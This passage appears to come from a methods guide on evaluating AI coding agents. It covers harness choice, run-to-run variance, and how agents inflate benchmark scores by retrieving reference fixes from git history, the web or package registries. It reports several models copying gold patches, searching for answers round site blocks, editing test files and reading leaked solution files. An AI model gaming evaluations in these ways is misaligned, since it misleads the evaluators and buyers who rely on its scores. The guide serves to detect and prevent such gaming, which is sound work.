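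Whether limits are equal also depends on what they measure. A limit in minutes penalizes a model whose provider responds slowly. A limit on steps ignores how much the agent does in each step, and a limit on money depends on prices. In UserSWE, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash had the same limits on conversation turns, and both solved 76.4% of tasks by the eighth turn. The average cost per task was 710.5 yuan for Fable and 4.3 yuan for DeepSeek. The score is a fair comparison of the models at equal numbers of turns, but a buyer with a fixed budget would also need to know the cost.

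Sometimes a harness can't enforce the chosen limit. *SpecPath* (2026), another test of coding agents, capped spending at $0.25 per run in one harness, but a second harness had no equivalent setting. The paper therefore compared results only within each combination of model, harness and budget.

SpecPath also separates the agent's failures from outside faults. A timeout, an empty patch or a failed test counts against the agent. If the model's provider refuses requests because of a usage limit, SpecPath allows up to three tries with the same budget. Evaluators need to set such a rule before the runs and apply it to every agent, because extra tries for one agent raise its score.

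### One harness for all, or each maker's own

An evaluator comparing models can run them all in one common harness or run each in its maker's harness. A common harness makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, while makers' own harnesses are closer to what customers use. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of model and harness.

Some reported gaps between harnesses are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a common harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of 0 to 8 points for the same model, but only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero.

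Running the same setup twice could also produce a gap like this. To test for that, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, the open-source harness OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. They then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, a plain repeat changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. Dan and colleagues got a similar result on their repaired tasks. Across three harnesses, GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's varied by 7.5.

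Many of the larger score gaps between harnesses appear where a model reaches a limit, such as the time limits on Terminal-Bench, and one harness handles it better. In Liu and Han's runs on a set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches the maximum length, and 33 of the 34 trials that ended this way failed. Raising the maximum seemed to help, though the improvement could be due to chance.

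In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's context, the text it can take into account at once, to 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old command output and stepped in if the agent repeated itself or stalled, the number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. This explanation doesn't cover every case. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set. Liu and Han did not identify a reason for the 14-point lead.

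A common harness can still put some models at a disadvantage. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on transcripts from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. Claude Opus 5.5, however, performed about the same in three harnesses, solving 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. For a claim about models, the best design is probably a common harness with generous limits, plus a second harness to check whether the ranking holds. Each maker's own harness is the right choice for a claim about products, with the same machine and limits for all.

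The evaluator has to check that each harness works properly in the test environment. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Dan and colleagues had to modify some containers before two of their harnesses would install. They also lost 13 trials because those harnesses and the grader used different versions of Node, the software that runs JavaScript programs.

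Harnesses often differ more in cost than in score. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per trial in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode. But the harness that sends the fewest tokens per step isn't always the cheapest, because some models take more steps in it.

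### How many runs a comparison needs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs by running twelve configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores for a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most likely next word, because there are still small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations.

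Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In two runs of one Django task, the same model produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. In one run it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. A standard approximation for comparing two averages gives

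n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of full benchmark runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median σ of 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Most published scores come from one run.

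Repeated runs also allow two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent solved a task in c out of m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. For a task solved in 5 of 10 runs, pass@2 is 78% and pass^2 is 22%. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 only 15.5%. Pass@k is relevant to a developer who can try several times and recognize a good result. Pass^k matters more when nobody will check the work.

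A few runs on a single task are even weaker evidence of which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times on their flight-delay task. Scores within a typical combination varied more than the six averages differed from one another. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Making three attempts still helped produce a better program, because the researchers could discard any that broke the rules and keep the best of the rest.

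More runs can't make up for too few tasks. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks and one run per harness, an evaluator would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the evaluator would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Giving every agent the same tasks helps because the evaluator can compare agents task by task, which cancels out differences in task difficulty.

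UserSWE does this, but it has so few tasks that GPT-6-Astra leads the next two agents by only one task at the eighth turn. Only 5 of the 55 pairs of agents differ reliably in the share of tasks solved by the end. When the score also gives credit for finishing in fewer turns, 17 pairs differ reliably, so recording how many turns each agent needs can reveal differences that a pass or fail result misses.

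## Measuring what internet access and repository history add to a score

An evaluator can measure how much open access adds to a score with a paired design, running the same agent on the same tasks under two conditions. In an open run, the agent can use the internet and the project's full version history. In a sealed run, the evaluator blocks the agent's access to the existing fix. The model, harness, request, time limit and hidden tests stay the same, so the difference between the two scores estimates what open access adds.

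Suppose that b tasks pass only in the open run and c tasks pass only in the sealed run. Over N tasks,

gap = (b − c) / N

standard error of the gap ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Some tasks will pass in only one run even if access makes no difference, because agents' results vary from run to run. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 4.8 five times on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The model solved 68.5% of tasks in an average run, and 73.0% in at least one of two runs. A second run therefore solves about 33 tasks (4.5%) that the first failed, and it should fail about as many that the first solved. This means two runs with the same setup disagree on about 66 tasks, and their scores can differ by about 2 points by chance.

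### Fixes left in the container

According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were finding information about later versions of the code in the repository's history. Git, the program that manages this history, stores a project's versions in a folder next to the code. The benchmark's builders had set the visible files to the base commit but left later versions in that folder. An agent that searched the whole history could find and read the developers' fix. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the fix is already inside the container.

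SWE-bench's maintainers fixed the fault by removing future history from the containers, and did further cleanup in early 2026. However, old copies remained in use, and Jain reports that Cursor had downloaded its containers before the fix. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms the fault and describes a switch to the fixed containers. Evaluators should therefore report which version of the containers they used when they publish a score.

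Adams, Patankar and Martin's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* found the same problem in SWE-bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder form of it. Its builders had removed other branches of the code but left release labels that could still lead to the solution.

Adams and colleagues found the leak while training a model at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The model had learned to search the repository's history for the reference solution. Xiaomi's report describes similar behavior in a training experiment with the model Qwen3-32B. A leak like this can therefore inflate a score and teach a model to look for leaks.

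Released models differ in how often they use the repository history. Datacurve, which makes a newer benchmark called DeepSWE, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix from the history in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, while most models did not use the history.

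Removing future versions largely stops this behavior. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to locate the causes of old bugs in distributed systems. An automatic check flags any attempt in which the original issue number appears in the agent's reasoning or tool use. It flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts when the container included future versions, and 4 after they were removed.

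### Cursor's open and sealed runs

In June 2026, Jain published a study of both routes, repository history and the web. Cursor sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models in the study. But Composer had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, so the results did not favor it.

Jain first built an auditor, an agent that reads transcripts and decides whether the tested agent retrieved the known answer. It examined 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts from Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting). The auditor was given the task and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor's judgments.

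In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and copied the fix almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it took the fix from the repository history. Among only the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Sometimes an agent could tell from the container that a fix existed. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the container's copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and started searching for the solution. In another run, an agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and gold patch.

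Jain then reran the benchmark in a sealed harness, which replaced the repository's history with a single saved version and blocked the internet except for approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Because the harness restricted internet access and removed the history at the same time, we can't tell from these drops how much each contributed.

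Jain also tested 18 configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual. All of them scored lower when sealed, by widely varying amounts. These are some of the results:

| Model and effort setting | Open | Sealed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
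| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Sealing changed the ranking as well as the scores. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. A buyer who compared only the open scores would have ranked Composer above Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 did better when neither model could look up the fix.

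Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, but notes that GPT models don't show the same increase. Their gaps on SWE-bench Multilingual ranged from 1.1 to 3.8 points, generally smaller than those of Opus 4.8 but similar to those of Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8's gap was larger at higher effort settings. It was between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest.

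The prompt also affects the result. Jain saw more retrieval attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. A newer model, Opus 5, looked for code online much less often. Dan and colleagues report that it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 open-network runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. The two studies used different models and harnesses and counted different events, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but the 57% figure for Opus 4.8 Max is not a general rate for strong models.

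### Why subtracting retrieved passes goes wrong

Removing every pass in which the agent retrieved the fix does not correct an open score, and Jain's figures show why. The task counts below are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Result for Opus 4.8 Max | Calculation | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in the open run | 87.1% of 731 | 637 | 87.1% |
| Passed after retrieving the fix | 63% of 637 | 401 | 54.9% |
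| Passed by deriving a fix | 637 − 401 | 236 | 32.3% |
| Passed in the sealed run | 73.0% of 731 | 534 | 73.0% |

Subtracting the tasks for which the agent looked up the answer would give it a score of 32%, but it solved 73% of the tasks in a sealed environment. The 32% is too low because the agent could often have solved the tasks it looked up without doing so.

How many of the 401 retrieved tasks could the model solve when sealed? Suppose that results don't vary between runs and that sealing affects only retrieval. The model would then solve the same 236 derived tasks again and fail the same 94 tasks it failed in the open run. The remaining sealed passes must come from tasks whose fix it had retrieved:

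(534 − 236) / 401 = 298 / 401 ≈ 74%

If a repeat run gains or loses up to 33 tasks, as Gupta and colleagues' figures for Opus 4.8 suggest, then between about 265 and 331 of the retrieved tasks (66% to 83%) passed when sealed. Even with no assumption about variation, at least 204 of them must have passed, because the other tasks can account for at most 236 + 94 = 330 of the 534 sealed passes.

Dan and colleagues checked this directly on the same benchmark. A leading model, which they do not name, copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. This is close to the estimate from Jain's figures, though the model could have found some fixes on other sites.

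The gap between the open and sealed runs, 103 tasks or 14.1 points, is a better measure of what open access adds. With 33 tasks passing only in the sealed run, the standard error formula gives a 95% range of about 11 to 17 points, so run-to-run variation can't explain the fall in score.

The sealed score may understate the model's ability. OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-bench Pro tests are overly strict, so an agent that copies the developers' fix passes, while one that writes its own correct fix may fail. Some of the 103 lost tasks may be failures of this kind.

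Memory can have the opposite effect, because sealing doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Jiang and colleagues looked for memorized answers by asking about 66 bugs without giving access to the code. Answers covered 17.1% of the faulty functions with the original issue number in the question and 21.1% without it. With access to the repository, coverage was 46.7%. Including the issue number didn't help, so there was no sign that the model had linked the answers to those numbers, though it could still have memorized the code in other ways.

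### Removing only the future history

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, isolated the effect of the history leak on SWE-bench Pro. They gave agents no internet access and compared the original containers with cleaned ones that had the same code but no future versions. Unlike in Jain's study, agents in both conditions kept the project's earlier history, which a developer could legitimately consult.

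They ran each model five times in the original containers. The results for six of the 13 models in their main comparison were:

| Model | Original containers | Cleaned containers | Fall in points | Tasks solved after viewing the exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 | 0% |
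| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

The original scores have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the cleaned scores are similarly precise, a fall of less than about 2.3 points could be due to chance. By that standard, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 clearly benefited from the leak. The other ten models' scores changed by at most about 1.1 points in either direction.

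The last column counts only runs where the agent opened the exact commit with the gold patch. An agent can also learn the fix from a later commit that contains the same change, or from a message that describes it. This could explain why Opus 4.6's score fell by more than its count of confirmed views. GPT-5.4's score fell by less than its count, probably because it could have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

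The result for Opus 4.6 conflicts with Jain's. The model's score fell by almost 7 points when Gupta and colleagues removed only future history, but by less than one point when Jain removed all history and restricted the web. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be due to the studies' different harnesses and prompts, since Jain found that prompts affect how often agents look for the answer. Gupta and colleagues' agents also had no internet access, which may have led them to search the history more. Neither study tested these explanations.

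How much a model gains from leaked version history can depend on its instructions. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues ran four Qwen models with their usual prompts, and then with added instructions to examine the version history before editing any file. With its usual prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% in the original containers and 49.7% in the cleaned ones, a difference within the margin of error. With the added instructions, it scored 66.8% in the original containers.

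Even without the added instructions, Qwen3-Coder Next scored 57.8% in the original containers and 43.4% in the cleaned ones. This 14.4-point drop was the largest of any model in the study. With the instructions, its score in the original containers rose to 64.5%.

These gains may not come entirely from leaked fixes. The instructions also told the models to read older history, which could help them understand the code. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need to give the same instructions to agents in the cleaned containers, but Gupta and colleagues report no such run.

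### GameLogicBench's network comparison

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested web access in a different kind of programming. Its 72 tasks ask agents to implement game rules, such as how a character climbs steps, in the Godot game engine. Twenty-three tasks take place in existing projects, and 20 tasks come from public repositories. The original code is therefore often available online, even though the tests are new.

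The researchers ran five combinations of model and harness on the 23 project tasks with open internet access, and paired each with a sealed run. Four of the five retrieved code from the original projects, and all four scored higher with open access. The researchers read a selection of the transcripts and found that agents had reused the code directly.

The transcripts are stronger evidence than the scores here. There are only 23 tasks, so each is worth 4.3 points. Opus 5 in Claude Code, the best combination when sealed, solved 10 tasks (43.5%). Che and colleagues ran three other combinations three times each on all 72 tasks, and the scores had standard deviations of 3.7 to 4.2 points. Scores on 23 tasks would probably vary more. Even if access had no effect, all four scores would rise about one time in sixteen, ignoring ties.

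Only the sealed runs included a note telling the agent that it had no internet access and should work from the files it had. Without the note, the agent might have wasted time on failed connections, but including it means that the two conditions differ in network access and, slightly, in their prompts.

### What else sealing removes

A gap between open and sealed runs can reflect more than copied answers. An agent without the web loses documentation, error-message searches and the source code of other libraries. If it can't install a package, it may fail a task it could otherwise have solved. Jain's harness avoids much of the package problem, but it blocks documentation and removes the project's past history. The 14.1-point fall for Opus 4.8 Max therefore doesn't measure only the value of retrieving fixes.

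Adams and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify. A task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 involved a path tracer, a program that renders images by simulating light. While searching for similar problems, the agent found a small path tracer on its author's website. That program had inspired the task, but the task was not a direct copy. Finding a similar solved problem is a normal part of engineering, and blocking the web would have prevented it.

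Research on question answering shows that search and leaked answers can have very different effects. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that search the web to answer medical questions. They credit Han and colleagues (2025) with the first formal discussion of "search-time contamination", in which a search returns material that reveals a benchmark's answer. The term is narrower than "runtime contamination", which also covers files left in a container.

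Wang and colleagues compared the agent Tongyi Deep Research with and without web search, and used a language model to detect leaked answers in what it retrieved. On the benchmark MedXpertQA, search raised the score from 28.5% to 40.6%. The language model found explicit answers in the retrieved material for only 23 of 2,450 questions, or 0.9%. Even if it missed some, contamination from retrieved answers can explain only a small part of the 12-point gain.

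On another benchmark, MedMCQA, the score rose from 72.5% to 87.3%, and the agent retrieved explicit answers on 24% of the questions. These leaks could explain a large part of the gain, although the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. The same search tool can provide mostly useful information on one benchmark and many leaked answers on another. Coding evaluators can't assume that either proportion applies to their benchmarks, because programming tasks depend on different resources.

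### A third arm

An evaluator can separate the two effects by adding a filtered run. The agent gets documentation, web search, packages and the project's past history, but the evaluator blocks the existing fix. This means removing future history and blocking the original repository, copies of it and later releases. The two parts of the gap are then:

value of access to the fix = open score − filtered score

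value of ordinary resources = filtered score − sealed score

In the earlier example of dates that export one day early, the sealed and filtered runs correspond to the first two tests, and the open run adds access to the maintainers' correction. The sealed run's container must include every package needed to build and test the project. Otherwise, failures caused by missing packages would inflate the measured value of ordinary resources.

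None of the studies above ran all three arms with the same model and coding tasks. Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of having the fix in the repository history, but did not measure the value of web access. Dan and colleagues' run with GitHub blocked resembles a filtered run, but they report no fully sealed run of that model for comparison. Blocking GitHub also removes access to the source code of other libraries, while leaving copies of the fix available on other sites.

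The search-enabled setup in BeyondSWE, with its list of blocked pages, is a suitable starting point for the filtered arm. The evaluator would still have to read transcripts from that arm, because an unblocked copy of the fix would raise the filtered score, making ordinary resources look more valuable than they are and access to the fix look less valuable.

Private tasks offer another check. If no public fix exists, the gap between open and sealed runs comes from ordinary resources, apart from run-to-run variation. An evaluator could compare that gap with the gap on public tasks of similar difficulty, language and package needs. A much larger gap on the public tasks would suggest that agents were finding existing fixes. This estimate is less direct than a filtered run because the two sets of tasks will never match exactly, but the evaluator doesn't have to find and block every copy of a solution.

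## Choosing and enforcing a level of network access

For a filtered run, evaluators can choose among several settings between an open network and none. Each setting lets the agent reach less than the one before it.

| Level | What the agent can still do | Where the fix can still come from | What stops working | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anything a developer can do online | Any site, including pages that display the benchmark's answers | Nothing | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
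| Open web with blocked sites | Search, read documentation, install packages | Copies on sites missing from the blocklist | Legitimate uses of the blocked sites | BeyondSWE's search-enabled setup |
| Approved package sources only | Install packages | Later releases of the project | Search and online documentation | Cursor's sealed harness |
| Stored documentation, no network | Read the manuals supplied with the task | Manuals written after the fix | Any lookup the evaluator didn't foresee | ProgramBench |
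| No network | Use the repository and the installed software | Files left in the container | All outside references and new packages | Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified |

### Leaving the web open

Some tasks need the open web. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to download a YouTube video of a text-adventure game and work out the player's moves. Adams and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 searched a website about speedruns (very fast playthroughs) for the answer. Blocking the web would have prevented this search, but it would also have prevented the agent from downloading the video.

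An evaluator can allow web access but set written rules against using certain sources. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the agent may browse the internet but may not consult the original authors' code or anyone else's replication.

A written ban can disappear during a long run. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Salle and colleagues studied this on two ProgramBench tasks, whose prompt forbids copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the first summary and about two were missing after the tenth. An agent may still follow a rule that its summary omits,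 but a network block works either way.

Sometimes the network is open only because the test software needs it. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Its test software, Harbor, needed internet access to install each agent on a cloud machine. The researchers therefore checked the agents' tool calls for lookups of the solution. Two OpenAI models had searched GitHub for content in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed. The researchers still recommend disabling internet access in future versions.

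This is far below the 57% that Jain found for Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The gap may come partly from SWE Atlas's newly written requests, which are harder to trace to a pull request, and partly from differences between the models. NIST reports that in CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 solved three puzzles with answers found online and o3 solved one. None of the other models, most of them older or weaker, did this. A low rate in one generation of models is therefore a poor reason to leave the network open for the next.

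### Blocking some sites or approving a few

Poolside tried blocking GitHub. According to Adams and colleagues, this worked well for the SWE-bench family, but the benchmark software needed GitHub to install the agent and run the tests, and agents could no longer read the source code of the libraries a project used. Some agents then looked for solutions, not always successfully, in web archives, on another code-hosting site and in package registries, the public services from which developers install libraries.

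An evaluator can avoid the installation problem by applying the block only while the agent is working. The other copies of the fix are harder to block. NIST cites Scale AI's finding that blocking one site, Hugging Face, which hosted many of the question sets Scale AI was using, lowered models' scores by about 15%. Popular open-source code is available in many more places, including every later release of the project.

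With an allowlist, the agent can reach only the sites that the evaluator has approved. Mistakes in an allowlist are also easier to notice than mistakes in a blocklist. If the agent needs a site that isn't on the allowlist, the connection fails and the error normally appears in the transcript. With a blocklist, the agent can copy the fix from a site the evaluator forgot to block, which raises the score without any error message.

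CAISI's cybersecurity tests use an allowlist that lets agents install packages and visit specific domains. NIST reports that agents in these tests had made legitimate use of documentation, reference sheets and FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI chose its policy after reviewing what agents had used the internet for. Other evaluators could run a few trials with open network access and review them in the same way.

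Package registries can leak the answer. In CAISI's SWE-bench runs, o3 sometimes obtained the corrected code by installing the library's newest version. An evaluator can prevent this with a mirror, a private copy of the registry that contains only packages released before the fix. The mirror should also block uploads, since one of the 2026 incidents described below involved a harmful package that an agent published on a public registry.

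### Stored documentation and fully offline runs

Evaluators can restore some of the information that an allowlist blocks by giving the agent a stored copy of the documentation. ProgramBench does a simple version of this, blocking the network but supplying the original program's documentation. For a bug-fixing task, the evaluator could save the manuals for the project and its libraries as they stood when the bug was reported, because a later manual might describe the corrected behavior or name a parameter that the fix introduced.

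The request should tell the agent where to find the copy. A fixed collection won't contain the answer to every obscure error message, so this kind of test measures how well an agent uses references but not how well it searches for them.

With no network access, the agent has only the repository and the installed software. CAISI now runs its coding tests this way but plans to keep monitoring the connections that agents attempt. Failed attempts show what the agents are missing, so if many agents try to install the same package, for example, the evaluator can add it to the container.

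Adams and colleagues object that many benchmarks need network access and that searching for context is a vital skill. This is a good argument for keeping some tasks online, such as the one with the YouTube video. The argument is weaker for an ordinary bug fix if the container already has the packages and manuals a developer would use.

Evaluators should state the level of network access they chose when they publish results. According to NIST, the documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI, which ran the benchmark with internet access, learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run it without. NIST recommends that benchmark developers document the access an agent should have.

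### Preparing a sealed container

Blocking network access removes only one source of answers and can break tasks that used to work, so an evaluator should take six steps before the first run.

1. Remove the repository's later history, including release labels and other branches. Raghavendra and colleagues deleted the whole history for SWE Atlas and started a new one. This is the safer option, but the agent loses past changes that a developer could have consulted. Rebuilding a container can also bring a leak back. Adams and colleagues found that the published containers for SWE-PolyBench, another repository benchmark, were clean, but the code for building them still left later history in place.

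2. Install the packages, the test tools and the harness in advance. Then apply the gold patch and run the tests with the network off. If they fail, the container is missing something, and agents would lose credit for it.

3. Clear the caches. Package installers and build tools often keep copies of what they download, which may include a later release of the project. The evaluator should also check which version of the project is installed, since a copy newer than the base commit may already contain the fix.

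4. Keep the hidden tests and the reference solution out of the container until the agent has finished. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of coding, office and security tasks, builds each container from the agent's working files alone and adds the grading files afterwards. CAISI once found that a Cybench configuration file within the agents' reach contained the solution, and that agents had discovered it. If the agent can see some of the tests, the evaluator should restore the original versions before grading. NIST reports that five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, which gained them nothing because the grader restores those files.

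5. Turn off the model provider's own search tools. Some providers run web search on their servers and send the results back with the model's replies. These results arrive through the connection to the model, which even a sealed container needs, so blocking the container's other traffic doesn't stop them. After disabling search in the harness, the evaluator can check by asking the agent about something published that week.

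6. Test the seal before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers of its unreleased models to confirm that the container can reach only the model, and to store the access keys for that connection elsewhere. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the container, under close human supervision and without internet access.

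### Fixes that the model remembers

None of these steps affects what a model learned in training. Song (2026, *Cross-Context Verification*) looked for memorized fixes by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each in separate sessions. The repositories had no later history, and the prompt contained only the issue text. Song reasoned that a model would reproduce a memorized fix in the same form every time, but that solutions it worked out itself would vary slightly, even at temperature 0.

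On two Django tasks, all five patches were identical and matched the gold patch exactly or almost exactly. The model took about five seconds per patch and wrote no analysis first. Although it hadn't seen the project's code, every patch fitted the repository and passed the tests.

Song combines these signs into a score:

contamination score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

where g is the patches' average similarity to the gold patch, d measures how much the patches differ from one another, and s is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of memorization. The two Django tasks scored 1.00 and 0.96, while the six tasks with varied solutions scored between 0.37 and 0.53. On the remaining task, the patches were nearly identical but didn't resemble the gold patch, and none of them could be applied. It still scored 0.64, because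 half of the score depends on consistency.

A model that hasn't memorized a fix may still write the same patch every time if the request practically dictates a short one. Song cites earlier research in which the issue or its comments gave away the solution for about a third of successful patches. This explanation is less convincing for patches that fit code the model hasn't seen, unless the issue quotes that code. The experiment shows that a model can probably reproduce some fixes in a sealed container, but nine selected tasks can't show how common this is. Song chose three of the tasks because of earlier reports of memorization, and on one of them the model produced varied solutions.

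Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear sign of memorization in SWE Atlas. They compared the lines added by successful patches with those added by the gold patch, using Jaccard similarity:

J = (lines found in both patches) / (lines found in at least one of them)

A copied patch would have a J close to 1. On the refactoring tasks, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. If the two patches are equally long, a J of 0.51 means that they share about two-thirds of their lines. Refactoring often moves existing code, so even independent solutions will have many lines in common. On the test-writing tasks, the averages were only 0.08 to 0.11.

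Comparisons like these can miss partial memory. A model may remember which file developers changed, or the idea behind the fix, and then write its own version. Song cites a study in which models recalled the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time for benchmark tasks, compared with up to 53% for outside material. An agent with this kind of memory could skip much of the search, even if it hasn't memorized the patch.

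### Changing the tasks

An evaluator can reduce the effect of memory by using tasks that the model can't have seen. One option is to keep collecting recent issues from GitHub, as the benchmarks SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do. With this approach, the evaluator can still publish every task.

This approach requires constant upkeep. Each new task needs a working container and checked tests, and the task stops being fresh once newer models have trained on data from the same period. Scores from different months come from different tasks, so comparing two models fairly requires running both on the same set. These benchmarks still need a network block because the fixes are public.

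Tasks from private repositories avoid both problems for as long as the code stays private, so the evaluator can leave the web open. Cursor takes this approach for its own tests. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* criticizes such company benchmarks because outsiders can't inspect the mix of tasks or rule out that the company chose tasks that favor its own agent. Keeping the code private also takes some effort, because every run sends it to the model's provider and the evaluator needs assurance that the provider won't train on it. As a compromise, CAISI uses a version of CVE-Bench that combines public tasks with private ones.

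The third option is to write new tasks. Of the 80 coding tasks in Tencent WorkBuddy Bench, 34 start from real changes to open-source projects. The team rewrote each as a short, informal request from a colleague, leaving out the cause of the problem and the original wording. An agent therefore can't find the original discussion by searching for the text of the request, but the original code is still public and a model may have trained on it. The other 46 tasks have no original code online, because the team built them as independent reimplementations or new projects.

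Tencent publishes the whole benchmark, including the tests and reference solutions, so anyone can audit it. But an agent with open internet access could find the answers, and future models may train on them. Tencent plans to release new versions periodically and suggests adding canary strings, which are unusual markers that help developers recognize the benchmark in training data.

Writing tasks also takes skilled labor. For SWE Atlas, software engineers wrote 284 tasks, and three experts independently reviewed each one. Short, informal requests need particularly careful review because the hidden tests may depend on details the requests leave out.

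### Agents that acted on real systems

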